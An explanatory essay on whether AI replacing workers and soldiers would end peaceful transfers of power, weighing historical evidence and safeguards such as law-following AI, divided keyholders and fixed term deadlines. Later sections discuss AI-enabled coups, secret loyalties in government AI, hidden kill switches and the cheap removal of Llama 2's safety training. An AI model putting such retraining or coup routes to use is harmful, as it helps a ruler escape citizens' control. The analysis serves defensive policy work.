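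Oil states still need workers and enforcers, so evidence from them understates what would happen if machines replaced these people as well as taxpayers. Iran's government spent much of its oil money on the military before 1979, but oil workers went on strike against the shah. He left the country in January 1979, and the last government he appointed fell in February, when the army declared itself neutral.

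## Evidence from armies, strikes and surveillance

Rulers with oil money still needed soldiers, but railways and missiles have changed how many soldiers a government needs. Von Knebel argues that citizens won the vote because rulers needed them to fight. If that is right, and the same need kept democracy going afterwards, democracy should have weakened when mass armies disappeared.

### Mass armies and the vote

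Before the railway, an army had to find most of its food in the country it marched through, so a force of a million men would soon have starved. Railways could supply armies of that size. Missiles later made mass armies less useful, because a few people could hit distant targets accurately. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The averages below cover only years in which a country was at war.

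| Century | Average size of armed forces | Average share of population serving |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

In comparisons of each country with itself at other times, armed forces were about 2 million larger after 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and the share of the population serving was about 2 percentage points higher. That share fell by a similar amount after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. There was no comparable jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the citizen army.

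The evidence that railways caused armies to grow is fairly good. Countries with more track raised larger armies, and governments that expected a war tended to take over existing railways instead of building more. The evidence that missiles caused armies to shrink is weaker, because a government might have bought missiles because it already wanted a smaller army. Armies may also have shrunk because great powers fought few wars after 1970.

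Most great powers adopted universal conscription only after they had railways, including Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. Technology therefore seems to have created the need for mass armies, but that doesn't settle whether this need led to wider voting rights.

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) models how war can lead to democracy. In the model, an elite can force men into an army, but they will fight hard only if they expect a share of the country's income afterwards. The elite can promise them regular payments or the vote, but it faces a commitment problem because it has less reason to keep its promise once the war is over.

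Suppose the elite has an income of 100 a year. Payments large enough to satisfy the soldiers would leave it with 75, and democracy would leave it with 70. If it promises the payments but doesn't make them, it keeps all 100 until the next war, when the soldiers won't fight and the country loses. The elite then permanently loses part of its income. The chance of war is 50 per cent in the year after a war and 5 per cent in each later year of peace, and the elite values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's.

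| Income the elite would lose by defeat | Would it keep a promise of the vote? | Would it keep a promise of payments? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | No | Soldiers don't fight |
| 65% | Yes | No | The elite grants the vote |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | The elite pays and keeps power |

The elite can promise the vote more credibly than payments, although the vote costs it more. It has to grant the vote only once, just after a war, when another is likely, whereas payments have to continue through long periods of peace, when soldiers hardly seem necessary. In this example, the elite grants the vote only if defeat would cost it between about 51 and 81 per cent of its income. The model thus implies that a moderate foreign threat favours democracy more than a grave one.

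Ticchi and Vindigni apply this to Prussia and later Germany, which had few natural borders. Its rulers abolished serfdom and introduced social insurance but kept most of the power. Britain and the United States were safer behind the sea, and gave their citizens the vote. The British electorate rose from 8 million to 21 million in 1918.

The explanation is hard to test, because nobody measured beforehand how much these elites expected to lose. Ticchi and Vindigni support the link between war and voting with a list of countries that adopted universal suffrage during or soon after the world wars. The list includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, but all four stayed neutral in the First World War. Britain extended the vote three times in the nineteenth century without conscripting anyone. Ticchi and Vindigni attribute those extensions to fear of revolution and to conflict within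 the elite. They call for a quantitative test of their theory.

Even if war and the extension of the vote are firmly linked, soldiers' leverage might not be the reason. *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) proposes that elites gave poorer citizens control over military spending because those citizens would pay less of the tax and so would choose to arm more heavily. This would strengthen the elite against foreign rivals, whether or not any soldier had threatened to refuse to fight.

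### What happened after conscription ended

In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, the elite can never take the vote back, so the model can't predict what happens when a country stops needing mass armies. Several democracies have stopped needing them, including Britain, which ended conscription in 1960, and the United States, which ended it in 1973. Since then, power has passed from one party to another after seven British general elections and eight American presidential elections.

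This counts against the view that the need for soldiers kept democracy going, but the view could still be right. The vote could outlast its original cause by generations, so sixty years may be too short a test. Governments might also need mass armies again. Sweden and Latvia abolished conscription and later brought it back, so a government that cheated its citizens during a long peace might regret it when it needed them to fight.

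Professional soldiers can also refuse orders, though they are fewer than conscripts and may feel less sympathy for a crowd. The end of conscription therefore reduced citizens' bargaining power over foreign wars much more than it reduced soldiers' power to refuse orders.

The most persuasive reply is that citizens of Britain and the United States, like those of oil-rich Norway, kept most other kinds of leverage over their rulers, and these may have been enough to preserve peaceful transfers of power. But this reply makes the leverage theory less alarming, because if any one kind of leverage is enough, AI would have to remove nearly all of them at once to end peaceful transfers.

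### Strikes and protest movements

The evidence about workers comes mostly from dictatorships. *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) records which social group dominated each major protest movement between 1900 and 2006. Democracy was most likely to follow when industrial workers led the protests. Movements led by the urban middle classes also did fairly well, though the evidence for them was weaker. Movements led by peasants rarely brought democratic reform.

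This is roughly what one would expect if leverage mattered, since factory workers can stop an economy more easily than scattered farmers. But Dahlum and colleagues suggest that the successful groups also wanted democracy more. The comparison doesn't show whether peasants failed because they lacked power or because they were fighting for land rather than elections.

Workers might also be readier to join a revolt against a government that is already weak. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study, tried to account for protest movements not arising at random. The link between industrial workers and democracy held up well, but it may not be causal.

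In *Striking it Free?* (2017), Butcher, Gray and Mitchell looked at whether national trade unions took part in civil resistance, meaning organised campaigns that rely on protests, strikes and other unarmed action. Campaigns that included unions were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail and more likely to lead to democracy. Larger campaigns were more likely to succeed in the short term but no more likely to lead to democracy.

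Butcher, Gray and Mitchell think unions help campaigns in two ways. The state depends partly on union members, which gives a campaign leverage, and the unions' local branches help the campaign survive repression. AI that replaced the members' labour would remove the first advantage. The branches would remain only if people still had a reason to belong to them. Dahlum (2023) argues in *Joining forces* that alliances across social groups can do more damage to a regime because they combine different resources and sources of leverage.

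The evidence is different for elected governments. *Labor Unions Are Not the “Bulwark of Democracy”* (Ahlquist and Ntounias, 2026) examines eleven recent episodes of democratic backsliding, in which an elected government weakens the courts, the press or other limits on its power to stay in office. It uses annual judgements by country experts, usually about ten per country, on which groups supported or opposed the regime. Most experts did not consider unions major opponents in any of the eleven episodes. In Poland and Mexico, most counted them among the government's supporters.

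Many unions now have few members who could stop anything important by striking. They rely instead on privileges that governments granted when unions were stronger, such as automatic collection of dues or seats on company boards. Governments now have leverage over these unions because they can withdraw those privileges, so a union leader may find it safer to cooperate.

The experts' judgements are a rough measure. Many experts seem to have confused support for the government of the day with support for the political system, since their answers changed sharply when Biden replaced Trump and when Lula replaced Bolsonaro. The findings also fit more than one theory. If workers' leverage protects democracy, democracy should suffer where unions are weak. But in Poland the governing party lost its majority in 2023 and left office that December although unions had supported it, so something other than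 organised labour was enough to remove it.

Ahlquist and Ntounias contrast these cases with South Korea. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and within hours the country's more militant union federation was organising a general strike. Ahlquist and Ntounias credit the unions, along with parties and civic groups, with defeating the attempt. They suggest that unions may resist a sudden seizure of power better than a slow erosion of democracy, because a sudden seizure is visible to everyone.

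But the strike can't have decided the outcome that night, because parliament voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it, before most people would have been at work. Parliament could vote because the troops sent to the building did not stop members from meeting. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have the members dragged out and that he had not done so, though Yoon denied giving such an order. The threat of a strike may have mattered more in the following days, when parliament was deciding whether to impeach Yoon.

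### When soldiers refuse and when they fire

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made the best-known statistical case that unarmed people can defeat a government. They compiled data on campaigns to remove a national leadership or win independence. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), which uses data extended to 2019, counts 628 such campaigns since 1900, of which 565 had ended. About 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded outright, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

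Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns have an advantage because they attract more people from more parts of society, which makes defection more likely. Soldiers may refuse to shoot, as in Serbia, or business owners may turn against the government, as many white employers did in South Africa after strikes and boycotts. The advantage remains when the comparison controls for regime type, military strength and level of repression.

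Critics object that the data may leave out small peaceful protests that the police crush within a week. If researchers recorded 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 51 succeeded, but missed another 50 that governments crushed early, the true success rate would be 34 per cent. Small armed revolts may go unrecorded too, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage of nonviolent campaigns would remain if every campaign were counted. The sociologists Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley also point out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, which may have contributed to their success.

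Defection is even harder to interpret. Soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who is about to fall, so some defections may result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. In Belgrade the crowd and the commanders emboldened each other, and counting campaigns cannot show how much each contributed.

Rulers whose soldiers and police obey them can survive protests and a general strike, as Bahrain's monarchy did in 2011. Most Bahraini citizens are Shia Muslims, but the royal family is Sunni and had recruited its army and police mainly from Sunnis, including many foreigners. In February, soldiers fired on demonstrators in the capital, Manama. Protests continued, and in March the trade unions called a general strike. Saudi Arabia then sent about 1,000 soldiers across the causeway between the two countries. Bahrain's forces cleared the protesters' main camp, and employers dismissed more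 than 2,000 workers.

Serbia's police came from the same towns as the miners and could expect to serve the next government. Many Bahraini police had no relatives among the protesters and feared what a government chosen by the majority would do to them. The Bahraini state also got most of its revenue from oil and employed many foreign workers, so strikes threatened it less. The contrast supports the leverage theory, but Bahrain also had a powerful ally next door, which Milošević lacked by October 2000. Bahrain's protesters were challenging a monarchy, while Serbia's were challenging a president who had lost an election.

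Chenoweth reports that as many as 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded since 2010. According to Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, since 2010 governments have defeated about 90 per cent of movements that demanded democracy. These sources cover different sets of movements, but both suggest that rulers now have less to fear from mass protest.

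One possible reason is that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them and provoke them into violence. They also seem slightly more willing to kill. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's earlier work, reports that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 met some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, though mass killings had become rarer. Nearly every government facing such a campaign has found somebody willing to shoot, so a few refusals are evidently not enough to protect a movement.

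Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements themselves. At their peak, campaigns in the 1990s involved an average of 2.7 per cent of the population, compared with 1.3 per cent for those since 2010. Recent movements have also relied too much on demonstrations, which show how many people are angry but don't deprive the ruler of anything he needs, and neglected general strikes. If this explanation is right, citizens have been using less of the leverage they still have. Success rates began to fall well before machines could replace soldiers, so a further fall would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

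These figures mostly concern dictators and foreign rulers, so they provide little evidence about presidents who lose elections. Two recent cases are more relevant.

Donald Trump lost the American election of November 2020. He asked Georgia's chief election official to find enough votes to reverse the result there, and pressed his vice-president, Mike Pence, to interfere with the final count in Congress. Both men were Republicans like Trump, and they refused. A crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021 but only delayed the count. Trump left office on schedule. The main American union federation had joined business and religious leaders in urging people to respect the result, but it didn't have to call a strike.

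In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro lost the election of October 2022. The heads of the army and air force later testified that he had discussed plans with them for overturning the result and that they had refused to take part. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted him of attempting a coup, which he denied. It also convicted the former head of the navy, who, according to the air force chief, had offered Bolsonaro his men. The two commanders who testified had good reason to distance themselves from the plot. American officials had also been warning Brazilian officers to respect the election.

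These cases show that an incumbent who loses an election and wants to stay in office still needs other people's help, and that a handful of refusals near the top may be enough to stop him. But the people who refused weren't necessarily protecting a bargain with workers or taxpayers. Pence and the commanders may have thought the law required them to refuse, or they may have expected the attempt to fail. Either way, their refusal mattered because the incumbent had no machine that could do their jobs.

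### Facial recognition and censorship in China

A government that identifies protesters early enough may never have to rely on its soldiers' willingness to shoot them. The most careful studies of this come from China, where local authorities bought facial recognition and other surveillance systems at different times, so researchers can compare places that had them with places that did not.

Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied facial recognition in *AI-tocracy* (2023). Local authorities bought more of it after unrest in their area, so the places with the most cameras also had the most unrest, and a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers used the weather to get around this. People are more likely to protest when the weather is good for being outdoors, but such weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition.

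This comes closer to establishing cause than most of the research on strikes or conscription, because local officials don't control the weather. It isn't conclusive. Places that bought the technology may have changed their policing in other ways at the same time. The counts of unrest also came from news reports, and a local government that was better at surveillance might have kept more protests out of the news. The companies that won the contracts went on to produce more new software, for private customers as well as the government, so buying tools for political control also helped the industry that made them.

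If a government can identify its opponents, it may not need to keep everyone else content. Xu Xu examined this in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) by comparing changes in Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance with changes in counties that had not yet done so. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more political activists and provide fewer public goods. In Acemoglu's model of protest, better detection likewise leaves citizens worse off on average. Xu's method assumes that the counties would otherwise have developed in similar ways, which is hard to check if the authorities first installed surveillance where they expected trouble.

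The increase in security spending suggests that surveillance did not make the police unnecessary. Many Chinese protests are about wages, land or pollution, and don't threaten the national leadership. A system that prevents a protest over unpaid wages might do much less against a crowd of several hundred thousand people who all know that the president has lost an election.

Repression can also make surveillance software worse. The political scientist Eddie Yang trained AI to censor Chinese social media posts. Such a system learns from what people write, but people who fear punishment avoid writing what they think, and censors delete much of what they do write. The more repression and censorship there had been, the less accurate the AI became. Its accuracy fell most in a crisis, when people suddenly began to say things they had kept to themselves.

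More data of the same kind did little to solve the problem, since it had the same gaps. Text from places with free speech did help, so a dictatorship could improve its censorship by using text from people it didn't control. Yang's results concern censorship and may not apply to cameras, which can record people's faces even if they hide their opinions.

A president who lost an election in a free country would have less of this problem at first, because his citizens would have spent years writing openly about what they thought of him, and his software could learn from what they wrote.

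## Whether a formal guarantee can replace lost leverage

Software that finds protesters and machines that obey orders would not change the law under which a defeated president has to leave. In Yugoslavia in 2000, that law took effect once police and army commanders stopped obeying Milošević. If machines replaced the commanders, a country could try to make the machines uphold the law instead. A strong version of the case against automation implies that this would fail:

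1. A guarantee that a defeated ruler will leave holds only if someone able to punish a breach will do so.
2. Until now, that someone has been the public, whose members work, pay taxes and carry out orders.
3. AI will remove the public's power to punish.
4. So no guarantee can hold.

Douglas and Duvenaud come close to this view when they call the vote a symptom of political power. The second premise is doubtful in countries where rival politicians or officers could punish the ruler, and the third is a forecast. Even if both are true, they show only that the old enforcer is gone. The conclusion also requires that only people with leverage can enforce a guarantee, and a machine built to enforce it might prove that wrong.

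The first premise is also too narrow. A bank vault protects money without punishing anyone. Similarly, a president whose police machines stopped working for him when his term ended might be unable to stay in office, even if nobody could punish him for trying.

### A president with automated police

Suppose a president loses an election by 49.4 per cent to 50.6 and has to hand over power in ten weeks. He claims that officials in two provinces falsified the count. His police force consists of 20,000 machines and a few hundred human supervisors. Machines also do most of the country's other work, so a strike would put little pressure on him.

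The defeated president wants the machines to seize the ballots in the two provinces, keep crowds away from parliament and, on the day his term ends, keep the winner out of the presidential offices. Seizing the ballots could be lawful if police needed to secure evidence, and so could clearing the streets if the crowd was violent. Keeping his opponent out would be lawful only if she hadn't won. The machines would keep him in office if they obeyed all three orders, but would sometimes refuse proper police work if they always refused such orders.

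### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which would obey the law only to keep their boss out of trouble. The paper argues that the law should keep henchmen out of sensitive government jobs, much as American law keeps people with serious criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces.

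The main reason given is that punishment after the fact works badly on machines. In one example, a prison warden punishes an insolent prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, and the prisoner loses his eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden and will probably receive compensation. If an AI warden did the same, he might have nobody to sue, because the AI isn't a legal person, the staff it deceived didn't knowingly do anything wrong, and the state may be immune.

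More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about how well lawsuits would restrain private companies that use AI agents. But few disputed that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

Older proposals for machines that obey the law involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read statutes and court decisions and reason about them with some reliability. A future agent could look up the law that applies to an order and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The agent would have to pass a test of how well it followed the law before a government could use it in a sensitive job.

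In the example, the machines would read the constitution and refuse to keep the winner out of office. Serbia's police commanders each had to guess what the others would do, but if all 20,000 machines ran the same software, they would refuse together, and the president couldn't win any of them over with a promotion. If the software misread the law, however, they would all make the same mistake.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* adds rules that depend less on a machine's legal judgement. One is geofencing, which would stop a weapon from working in certain places. Others would limit how much autonomous force one person could command, or require several people to approve its use. The government would have to log what its AI systems did, and software would report suspicious behaviour to a court or a legislative committee.

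A geofence around parliament would stop the president from sending machines there, without any machine having to decide who had won the election. It would also stop the machines from defending parliament against a mob like the one that attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. If he tried to seize the ballots, the legislature would learn of it from the logs, but somebody would still have to stop him.

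Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most ambitious version of the reply in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They argue that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years or more. The goals of human institutions change because members die and their successors interpret the rules differently, but people can copy software exactly and check the copies against one another.

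Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an institution could use AI to enforce a constitution. Its founders would train an AI system to understand the constitution, give it the goal of enforcing it, and grant it the power to do so. They would store copies of the system in several places. As later versions learned and changed, the founders or their successors could reload the original and have it check whether the new versions still had the same goals.

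If this is possible, a guarantee could last far longer than one that relied on miners being willing to strike. In the example, the original system could discover that the president's engineers had secretly retrained the police. However, the argument is about what would be possible if powerful governments agreed to create such an institution and let it defend itself. The main difficulty is giving it enough power, because it would need more force than the president could command. Elected politicians would therefore have to create something that none of them could overrule.

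### Who could change the machines

The president has ten weeks to get around an automated police force that refuses his orders. He could have engineers retrain it, load an earlier version of the software or buy a different system. Retraining can be cheap for anyone who has the model. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid the safety training of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for less than $200. A police system would be harder to access than an open model, but an incumbent government can give its engineers access and spend more on the work.

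O'Keefe and colleagues suggest building the protection into the hardware. iPhones already restrict which apps people can install, and computer chips could similarly block any AI agent that lacks a certificate that it follows the law. The president's engineers could still retrain the police software, but it wouldn't run until someone certified it. The protection would then depend on the head of the certifying body refusing to sign. If the president can dismiss her, he can remove the protection without altering the chips.

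An incumbent could also remove the guarantee well before an election. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is currently a Pentagon directive, which the government could rescind at any time. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a popular president installs AI systems across the government that put his instructions first and make only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it. If this happened three years before an election, the guarantee would be gone by the time he lost. Resistance to the change would be harder to organise because nobody could yet point to a stolen election.

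Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards. It replies that he couldn't remove all of them alone, and that leaders may think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. The earlier example of a single loser's decision shows why the second point matters. The loser stayed only if his chance of success was above 40 per cent. A breakable guarantee would still make such a person leave if breaking it were slow, visible and uncertain enough to bring his chance below that figure.

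Safeguards against one abuser can also help another. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that a well-meaning company might hide a switch in its AI systems so that it could disable them if a government used them to seize power. An audit meant to find secret loyalties would find that switch too. In the disputed election, removing it would protect the country from the company but leave the company unable to stop the president.

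Refusing to help the president would also not make him leave. Law-following machines might stay in their depots while he remained in his office behind a few hundred armed supporters. To remove him, they would have to start taking the winner's orders, so somebody would have to give her the passwords and the system would have to recognise her as president.

### Who decides who won

In November 2010 Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, lost an election to Alassane Ouattara by about 46 per cent to 54, according to the electoral commission. The day after the commission announced this result, the Constitutional Council, led by an ally of Gbagbo, threw out votes from the north and declared him the winner. The United Nations, which had monitored the election, recognised Ouattara. Gbagbo stayed in power until April 2011, when Ouattara's forces captured him with French and UN help. About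 3,000 people had died in the fighting.

An automated police force that followed the country's highest constitutional authority would have served Gbagbo. It would have been working as designed, because the Council had the legal power to announce the result. The alternative is to let the machines decide for themselves that the Council was wrong, but then they could overrule an honest court as well as a corrupt one. O'Keefe and colleagues are wary of this alternative because an AI system that acted on its own unusual reading of the law could threaten the whole legal order.

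O'Keefe and colleagues consider a compromise in which the AI predicts how a court would rule. It would have to ignore the chance that someone bribes a judge or hides evidence, since these affect who wins a case but not who is in the right. But many rules that bind a government never come before a court. In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring machines to reject some of those interpretations would intrude on the president's constitutional powers.

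The compromise would also put great pressure on the courts. If one judge's ruling changed the behaviour of every police machine in the country, the president would need only one friendly judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest panels of three, drawn at random from around the country. Suppose a third of judges would side with the president whatever the evidence. If he can choose the judge, he is certain to win. If the judges are drawn at random, the chance that most of the panel favours him whatever the evidence is 26 per cent with three judges and 14 per cent with nine. These odds assume that he hasn't appointed most of the judges or taken control of the draw.

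A fixed date would leave police machines less to judge. An American president's term ends at noon on 20 January, even if the election result is still disputed. The machines could stop accepting the president's orders at that moment and take orders from an interim office-holder until the dispute was settled. They would need only a clock and the constitution's date. The president would then have to prove that he had won to regain control, whereas under most arrangements his opponent has to dislodge him.

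He could still try to use the machines before the deadline, or persuade the legislature to postpone it because of an emergency. The interim office-holder might also enjoy the job and prolong the dispute to keep it. But a postponement would be public, so citizens and judges could recognise it more easily than a change in how the police software interpreted electoral law.

### How to correct a mistaken rule

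The people who write a guarantee can't foresee every dispute. Suppose they tell the machines to obey whoever the electoral commission certifies. In Belgrade, machines with this rule would have enforced the commission's false result, and there would have been no police commanders to disobey Milošević.

This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues don't want AI to follow every law perfectly. They note that legal systems develop partly because people sometimes disobey, and they leave open how often an AI agent should do so. A machine with some freedom to disobey could have refused to enforce the false result, but it could also have refused to enforce a true one that it wrongly judged fraudulent.

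The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe would be especially hard to correct, because the features that stop a president from changing its goals also stop later voters from changing them. Founders could include an amendment procedure, but a president with a large enough majority could use it too.

A delay could reduce this conflict. The American constitution says that a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next election to the House of Representatives, so members can't vote themselves an immediate rise. A similar rule could delay any change to whom the police machines obey until after the next handover. Voters could still correct mistakes over time, but a president who had just lost would be bound by the old rule.

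But software sometimes needs urgent repairs, for instance when someone finds that a foreign army could take it over. Someone must have the power to make those repairs without waiting, and the president could try to disguise a change to whose orders the software follows as one of them. The delay therefore works only if independent experts can inspect each repair, which adds another group of people who must be willing to say no.

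In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) object to leaving such matters to AI for a different reason, arguing that outsourcing the final choice in a democracy destroys what makes it worthwhile. A machine that reliably installed the rightful winner would be useful to voters, but it would take over part of the election if it also decided who that winner was.

### Divided control and human consent

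Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. In the example, the legislature might split the police into twenty forces of 1,000 machines, each under a different commander. To use all 20,000, the president would have to win over the commanders one by one. With several suppliers, a fault or a secret loyalty in one supplier's software wouldn't affect the whole force.

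Splitting the force further isn't always safer. Suppose that 3,000 machines are enough to hold the capital if nobody else intervenes, so the president needs three of the twenty commanders. If each decides independently and is 15 per cent likely to join him, the chance that at least three do is about 60 per cent. If one such commander controlled the whole force, the chance would be 15 per cent, although that commander might take power himself. Divided control protects the country only if the other seventeen commanders would be willing to use their machines against those of the three.

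Requiring consent avoids this weakness because most of those in charge have to agree, so the president can't act with just a few willing people. Suppose five keyholders must approve any use of the police in the capital. The president's appointees always agree, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. He can stay in power if he gets approval, and he leaves if his chance of getting it is below 40 per cent. The last column shows how often a proper request would succeed in an emergency if every keyholder would approve it but each had only a 90 per cent chance of being available in time.

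| Approvals needed | Keyholders loyal to the president | Chance he gets approval | His better choice | Chance a proper emergency request succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 49% | Stay | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 10% | Leave | 92% |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 36% | Leave | 92% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 100% | Stay | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 20% | Leave | 59% |

If four of the five keyholders must approve, the guarantee holds if the president gains one more keyholder but fails if he gains two. Requiring all five protects the country even if he gains two, but the police would fail to respond to about two emergencies in five. How the keyholders are chosen therefore matters as much as how many must approve. If the opposition, the courts and the provinces each choose one, the president can't replace those keyholders by dismissing his own officials.

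Keyholders have a veto, but citizens have one only if they can choose the keyholders and the keyholders are willing to use it. Five people are also easier to threaten than the thousands of officers they replace. A ruler could use the machines to threaten them, unless the software required the keyholders' approval before the machines could act in the keyholders' own homes and offices.

A country could also refuse to automate some jobs. Human officers might guard the ballots, parliament and the presidential offices, while machines did the rest of the police's work. Those officers could then refuse a defeated president's orders where obedience mattered most. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when governments should go without AI agents. They point out that such limits could make public services worse, and that a government may need trusted AI systems to supervise other AI systems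 or to keep up with foreign rivals. These objections apply less to keeping human guards at a few buildings than to banning government AI altogether. But the guards' refusal would achieve little if the president could send in the 20,000 machines outside.

### Taxes and shares in AI

A tax on AI could replace some of the revenue that governments would lose if people stopped working. *Position* proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill for their systems' output. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company would pay 10 cents on every dollar it charged for tokens. Data centre operators would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. The tax would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries with no AI companies would receive money too.

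The proposal gives a government income, some of which the government may pass on to citizens, but it doesn't give citizens a way to withhold the tax. When the president refuses to leave, the data centres keep reporting and the money keeps arriving in a treasury he controls. He could also stop payments to the two provinces whose votes he disputes. The tax could make him more secure, as oil money may have done for some rulers.

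Giving citizens a legal right to the money would help only a little. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, under a formula set by law. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half of it because the state was short of money. The following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the dividend still depended on the state's ordinary budget, so the governor could veto it. Alaskans could vote against politicians who cut the dividend, but citizens who relied on a legal right to payments because their votes no longer counted could not.

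Voting shares in AI companies could give citizens power as well as income. Citizens who together owned most of the company that ran the police system could elect its directors, who could stop the service if the president broke the law. This would be a real veto but a slow one, and the directors would have to act within ten weeks. The president could also take over the company or forbid it to stop the service. Citizens would also have to keep their shares. In 1992 Russia began giving everyone a voucher that could buy shares in state companies, but many people sold theirs for cash, and managers and a few rich investors soon acquired much of the ownership.

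Hadshar describes a future in which citizens receive income but have little control. Elections continue, but AI systems run by large technology companies help the parties choose candidates, who compete by offering better state payments. Nobody has a job, people grow richer, and a small group decides foreign policy and investment. The president in the example might leave office on time there, because the companies would have little reason to care which approved candidate won.

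### Pressure from other states

Foreign governments have sometimes made a defeated ruler leave. Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled the Gambia since 1994, lost an election in December 2016. He conceded, then rejected the result a week later. In January 2017 other West African states sent troops across the border, and he went into exile. The Gambia's army chief had said that his men wouldn't fight. An army of machines might have fought, and those states might then have decided that enforcing the Gambia's election result wasn't worth a war.

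Economic pressure also worked partly through the people rulers had to pay. During the crisis in Côte d'Ivoire, the regional central bank recognised Ouattara's government as the one entitled to use the country's account, which made it harder for Gbagbo to pay his soldiers and officials. Rulers don't have to pay wages to police machines. In the disputed election, other states could cut off the machines' spare parts and any foreign software, but the president could prepare by stockpiling parts and running an open model.

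Foreign pressure could weaken further in the longer term. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* raises the possibility that advanced technology will make defence permanently easier than attack, though it mostly has distant space settlements in mind. If something similar happened between countries on Earth, a ruler could ignore his neighbours' armies. Hadshar points out that rivals helped bring down both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the first by conquest and the second by outcompeting it. She worries that AI could let powerful states make deals to divide the world and have machines enforce them forever. Under such deals, no rival would be trying to weaken the president, whatever he did at home.

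Even when foreign pressure works, the veto belongs to foreign governments rather than citizens. Neighbouring governments might recognise the winner because she won, or because she promised them a pipeline. Citizens can give them information about the count, as Serbia's volunteers did with their parallel tally, but can't make them act on it.

### Promises made before the leverage is gone

All these arrangements would be easier to obtain while citizens can still strike and police officers can still refuse orders. *Position* therefore calls for an early token tax. Forethought says its safeguards must be in place by the time AI could help someone stage a coup, and it sees an opportunity in the annual defence and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass.

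Acting early isn't enough if citizens obtain only a benefit. Suppose that unions call off a general strike in return for a yearly payment from AI profits. Ten years later, machines do the work and another strike would achieve nothing. The government can then stop the payments without consequences for itself, which is the commitment problem in its most severe form.

If the unions instead obtain the right to choose two of the five keyholders, and changes to the police software need four approvals, the government can't withdraw that right without the help of at least one keyholder the unions chose. This transfers control because the unions can use their power to prevent its removal. A seat on an advisory committee or a right to read the logs wouldn't let them do that. Voters can use their votes to protect the right to vote only as long as governments that lose elections leave office.

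Control can also weaken over time, since the unions might have few members left by the time anyone needs their keyholders. Ahlquist and Ntounias found that weak unions with privileges to protect often prefer to cooperate with a government. A keyholder chosen by an organisation that nobody depends on may stop representing anyone, or may sell her approval. It would be safer to spread the power to choose keyholders among groups that are likely to disagree, including the opposition party, than to give it all to the group that is strongest today.

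The opposition party may be the most useful of these groups, because it has reason to want the rule even without workers or soldiers behind it. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have good reason to support strong safeguards if they don't know who will end up in control. Two parties that both expect to lose some elections are in roughly that position. Each would like unrestricted command of the police machines but has more to fear from the other having it. They could agree on divided keys and a fixed expiry date for the president's authority even if neither cared much about citizens. That agreement would be hardest to reach once one party expected never to lose again.
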